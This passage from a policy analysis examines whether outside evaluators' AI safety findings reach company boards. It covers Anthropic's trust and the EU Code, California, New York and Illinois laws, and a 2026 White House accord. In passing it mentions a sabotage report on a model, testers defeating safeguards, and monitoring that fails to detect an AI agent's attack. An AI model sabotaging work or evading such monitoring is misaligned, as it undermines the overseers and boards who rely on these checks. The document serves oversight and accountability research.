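Timing is the main weakness. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR's review of the sabotage report on it followed in March. A trustee who relied on the public review would have learned METR's opinion after the launch. She would have needed to see a draft or talk to METR to learn it before then.

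Directors also can't rely on publication to learn of reviews by evaluators that need Anthropic's approval to publish, such as SecureBio. If Anthropic withheld approval, directors would learn of the review only from management or the evaluator. A written duty to inform the board would be most useful for these reviews, because nothing else guarantees that directors will hear of them.

#### What the trust could do with a finding

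Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public offering, says the trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust otherwise has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and there are five of them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

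Suppose the trustees learned on a Monday that an evaluator had found a serious weakness in a model due for release that Friday. They could not order a delay themselves, but they could urge the directors they had elected to vote for one, and those directors would have enough votes to pass it. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but it would be difficult to find and brief new directors by Friday. The threat of removal is therefore probably more useful than removal itself, at least when a decision must be made in days.

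The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body. If that's right, sending the trustees an evaluator's report might not be enough, because they would also need someone independent of management to explain how serious the findings were.

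Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, so Mowshowitz may be too harsh. A trustee who doesn't know AI safety could also rely on a colleague who does. But because their backgrounds vary so much, the five trustees will not all be able to judge, for example, whether a flaw in the monitoring of AI agents is minor.

#### Evidence of receipt at Anthropic

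No public testimony like Kolter's exists for Anthropic. The filing is stronger evidence than a press release because a company can be held liable for false statements to investors, but it establishes the trust's voting rights, not what the trustees have read. The rule of 2024 and 2025 gives some reason to think that outside feedback reached the board and the trust while the rule was in force, but this is an inference from a promise, and no known account by a director, trustee or evaluator confirms it.

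METR's embedded team could supply such an account, since it can publish findings about Anthropic's safety practices without the company's approval. Those findings could include whether the directors received an evaluator's report before a launch, which the team could ask the staff who prepare the board's papers.

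## What laws, codes and accords require

A company can rewrite its safety framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so it can drop a promise to inform directors. Laws are harder to change. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, and in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Only the accord clearly calls for outside evaluators' reports to go to directors.

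### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission starting on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", companies must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act lets them choose between internal and outside testing.

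The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one detailed way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show its compliance with the Act in another way. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025 but still has to obey the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers testing. In an accompanying statement, the experts who led the drafting say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties.

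#### Outside testing and the AI Office

Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This is not required if the model is at least as safe as one the signatory has already assessed, or if the signatory looked early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

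The Code's terms are fairly generous to evaluators. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while the British institute's light tests take one to two weeks. The company also may not store or analyse the testers' prompts or the model's answers without the testers' permission. The British institute has had to ask developers for a similar guarantee.

By the time the company puts the model on the market, it must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It must also explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead, and include any available reports they wrote.

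The company includes the evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. A company could hardly rely on an evaluator's duty of confidentiality to it, because the company can waive that duty. The confidentiality exception makes more sense for a report that contains private test questions or another firm's secrets. Even then, the company would have to give the office the relevant results.

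The office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security laws require. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must justify the release and describe any influence the evaluators had on it, but need not include their reports. The office might therefore not see the evaluators' reports until three weeks after the launch.

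The Code also lets a company have its evaluators write to the office directly about the access and resources they had, instead of describing these itself. An evaluator who had only two days with a model could then tell the office so herself.

#### Secrecy and publication

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that companies send them. The public receives much less than the office does. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

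Evaluators have firmer rights once a model is on the market. Signatories must usually give some evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can't block or delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure and meet the Code's other conditions.

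This is stricter than the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, which require its written approval and set no deadline for giving it. But the Code sets no such limit for tests before release, when a finding is most likely to affect the launch.

#### Supervisory bodies

Measure 8.1 is the closest the Code comes to mentioning directors. It requires a signatory to make someone responsible for giving assurance to "the management body in its supervisory function or another suitable independent body". At an American company, the supervisory body would normally be the board. The assurance covers whether the company's procedures for assessing and reducing risk are adequate, and it comes from inside the company and, "as appropriate", from outsiders.

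An internal auditor could meet this requirement by reporting that the company hires qualified testers and gives them enough time, without mentioning that the testers had defeated the safeguards. A company could also assign the oversight to an independent council, and its own directors might then receive nothing.

However, a body can't oversee risk assessment properly without seeing the important results, and the Code says people with these responsibilities should have access to information. The Code therefore implies that some supervisory body should learn of serious outside findings, but it gives no director a right to an evaluator's report.

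### California's SB 53 and the 2026 measures

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The law requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and any involvement of third-party evaluators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

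Under California's SB 53, a company could describe the evaluators' involvement in a sentence such as "METR tested the model for three weeks", but it would still have to summarise the results of assessments made under its own safety framework, which might include METR's. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so publishing only the reassuring half of an outside finding would carry a legal risk. That risk is small for a company of this size, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

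California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The developers write these summaries themselves and don't have to attach an evaluator's report. California's officials may therefore learn little more about the outside tests of a newly released model than anyone who reads the developer's website, whereas the EU's AI Office should receive the full results.

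SB 53 mentions directors in its section on whistleblowers, which requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers and violations of the law anonymously within the company. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

An engineer who thinks management's briefing to the board left out a danger found by outside testers could use this process to report it to the directors, without having to work out whether company policy allows her to email them. But the directors might not see her report for three months, and the model could be on sale by then. The process covers only serious dangers and breaches of the law. Outside evaluators can't use it because they are not employees.

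SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A promise to show the board every outside report would be legally binding while it stayed in the framework. But this gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. The state could use that choice to press companies to specify who reads outside findings.

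Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, cover the organisations that check AI companies. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. An early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. These drafts mainly covered who may do the checking, so they are poor evidence of what the 2026 texts require about delivering the results. It remains unclear whether either measure entitles directors to see any results.

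### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended Act as following the same model as California and Illinois, so large developers in New York will probably have to publish similar summaries of their risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them.

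Accounts differ on whether New York also requires an audit. Capitol News Illinois reported that New York requires one independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. But Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists New York's amended Act among laws that generally rely on companies' own assessments and disclosures, and calls independent verification a significant new requirement in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine also treats the mandatory audit as a distinctive feature of the Illinois law.

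The two law firms are probably right, because they were comparing the statutes for clients who have to comply with them. The single-audit requirement may come from an earlier version of the New York bill. Even if the requirement exists, directors would learn nothing from one audit about the models their company builds afterwards. The Act does not appear to require anyone to send outside findings to directors.

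### Illinois's annual audits

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Like California, Illinois requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They must do this before or when they deploy a model.

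The auditing rules start a year later. A large developer must hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", beginning on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large.

#### An audit of compliance

A tester might try to find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, while a compliance auditor checks whether the company published a safety framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. A company could therefore pass the audit by following its procedures even if its model is dangerous, or fail just for publishing its reports late.

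Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315 and Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code as examples of regulation that covers third-party evaluation, but only the Code requires outsiders to test models. SB 315 requires a company to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The paper quotes some loosely worded existing descriptions. Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for work with third parties "when available and feasible", so an auditor would struggle to show that either company had broken its promise.

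#### The route of the audit report

1. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality terms.
2. The auditor gives the company a signed report on whether it has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and a detailed assessment of its internal controls.
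3. Within 30 days, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.
4. The company keeps the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

State officials would normally read the same redacted report as the public, since the company may keep its redactions even when officials ask for access. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps in an investigation.

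The company may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The auditor is best placed to notice a redaction that breaks this rule, but the company's confidentiality terms might prevent the auditor from objecting publicly. METR's agreement with Anthropic is better on this point because it lets METR dispute redactions publicly.

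Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, its business partner.

#### What the audit could do for directors

Under the auditing rules, the report goes to "the large frontier developer". The rules don't specify who inside the company receives it, so in practice it might be the general counsel. The report may also arrive too late to affect a launch. If a company releases a model in March 2028 and receives its audit report on 1 December, the model will have been in use for about nine months when the public version is due on 31 December.

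The audit could still help directors indirectly. The auditor must examine whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its duties. If the safety framework promises that a board committee will read every outside test report before a launch, the auditor should also check whether the committee did so and report a material failure. The Illinois audit could then provide independent evidence of what directors received, which is still missing for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if the company has made such a promise.

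### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord's text is public, but the text of the voluntary framework for early government access to models, described in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (Breaking Defense, 2026), is not.

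The accord has four layers. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the whole arrangement

Under the fourth layer, outside evaluators report to the directors. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which the committee will "oversee and receive reports from" the teams that run the controls and "the internal and external auditors and evaluators". The committee must also ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

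This promise is clearer than anything in the EU Code or the known provisions of the state laws. Reports "from" evaluators most naturally means the evaluators' own reports, although a company might argue that management's summary is enough. Microsoft did not sign. The promise is new for Google, Meta and xAI, whose safety frameworks in 2025 had no route for outside findings to reach directors.

Under this wording, the committee still might not receive some important results. The outside assessment covers whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A report that monitoring had failed to detect an agent's attack would fit that description, but a finding that a new model can design a pathogen might not. It's also unclear whether a government institute counts as one of the company's evaluators. If it doesn't, the committee could receive METR's report on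 the company's monitoring but never see the British institute's tests of the model itself. The clause on the committee also sets no deadline, so a report could reach the directors after the launch.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which could specify when a committee must receive a report and whether it must receive the full version.

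By early December 2026, OpenAI had presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments, and the companies' board committees aimed to hold their compliance meetings by 31 January 2027. No company is known to have announced that its committee had received an outside report under the accord. OpenAI's directors may have received outside reports through their existing Safety and Security Committee, but not necessarily because of the accord.

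The signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified them, directors could gain a legal right to evaluators' reports. A federal law might also replace the Illinois audits, because SB 315 lets developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard that requires equivalent audits. The accord is unlikely to qualify, since it isn't legally binding.

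### Delivery to directors under each text

| Text | Status and date | Who must receive outside findings | What the company may withhold | Delivery to directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; a way to comply with AI Act rules in effect since 2 August 2025 | AI Office, by launch or up to 15 business days later | From the office: what national security laws protect, and evaluators' reports covered by confidentiality. From the public: also commercial and security details | Implied: a supervisory or other independent body must get assurance about risk procedures |
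| California SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | The public, in the company's summary | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | Absent for evaluators' findings; required for certain employee reports |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | 2026 measures | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Probably the public, in the company's summary | Probably similar to California | No known duty |
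| Illinois SB 315 | In effect from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Test results: the public, in summary. Audit report: the company, then the state and the public | Trade secrets, security-sensitive details and anything another law protects | Absent from the auditing rules |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | An independent committee of the board | Not specified | Expressly promised, but not legally required |
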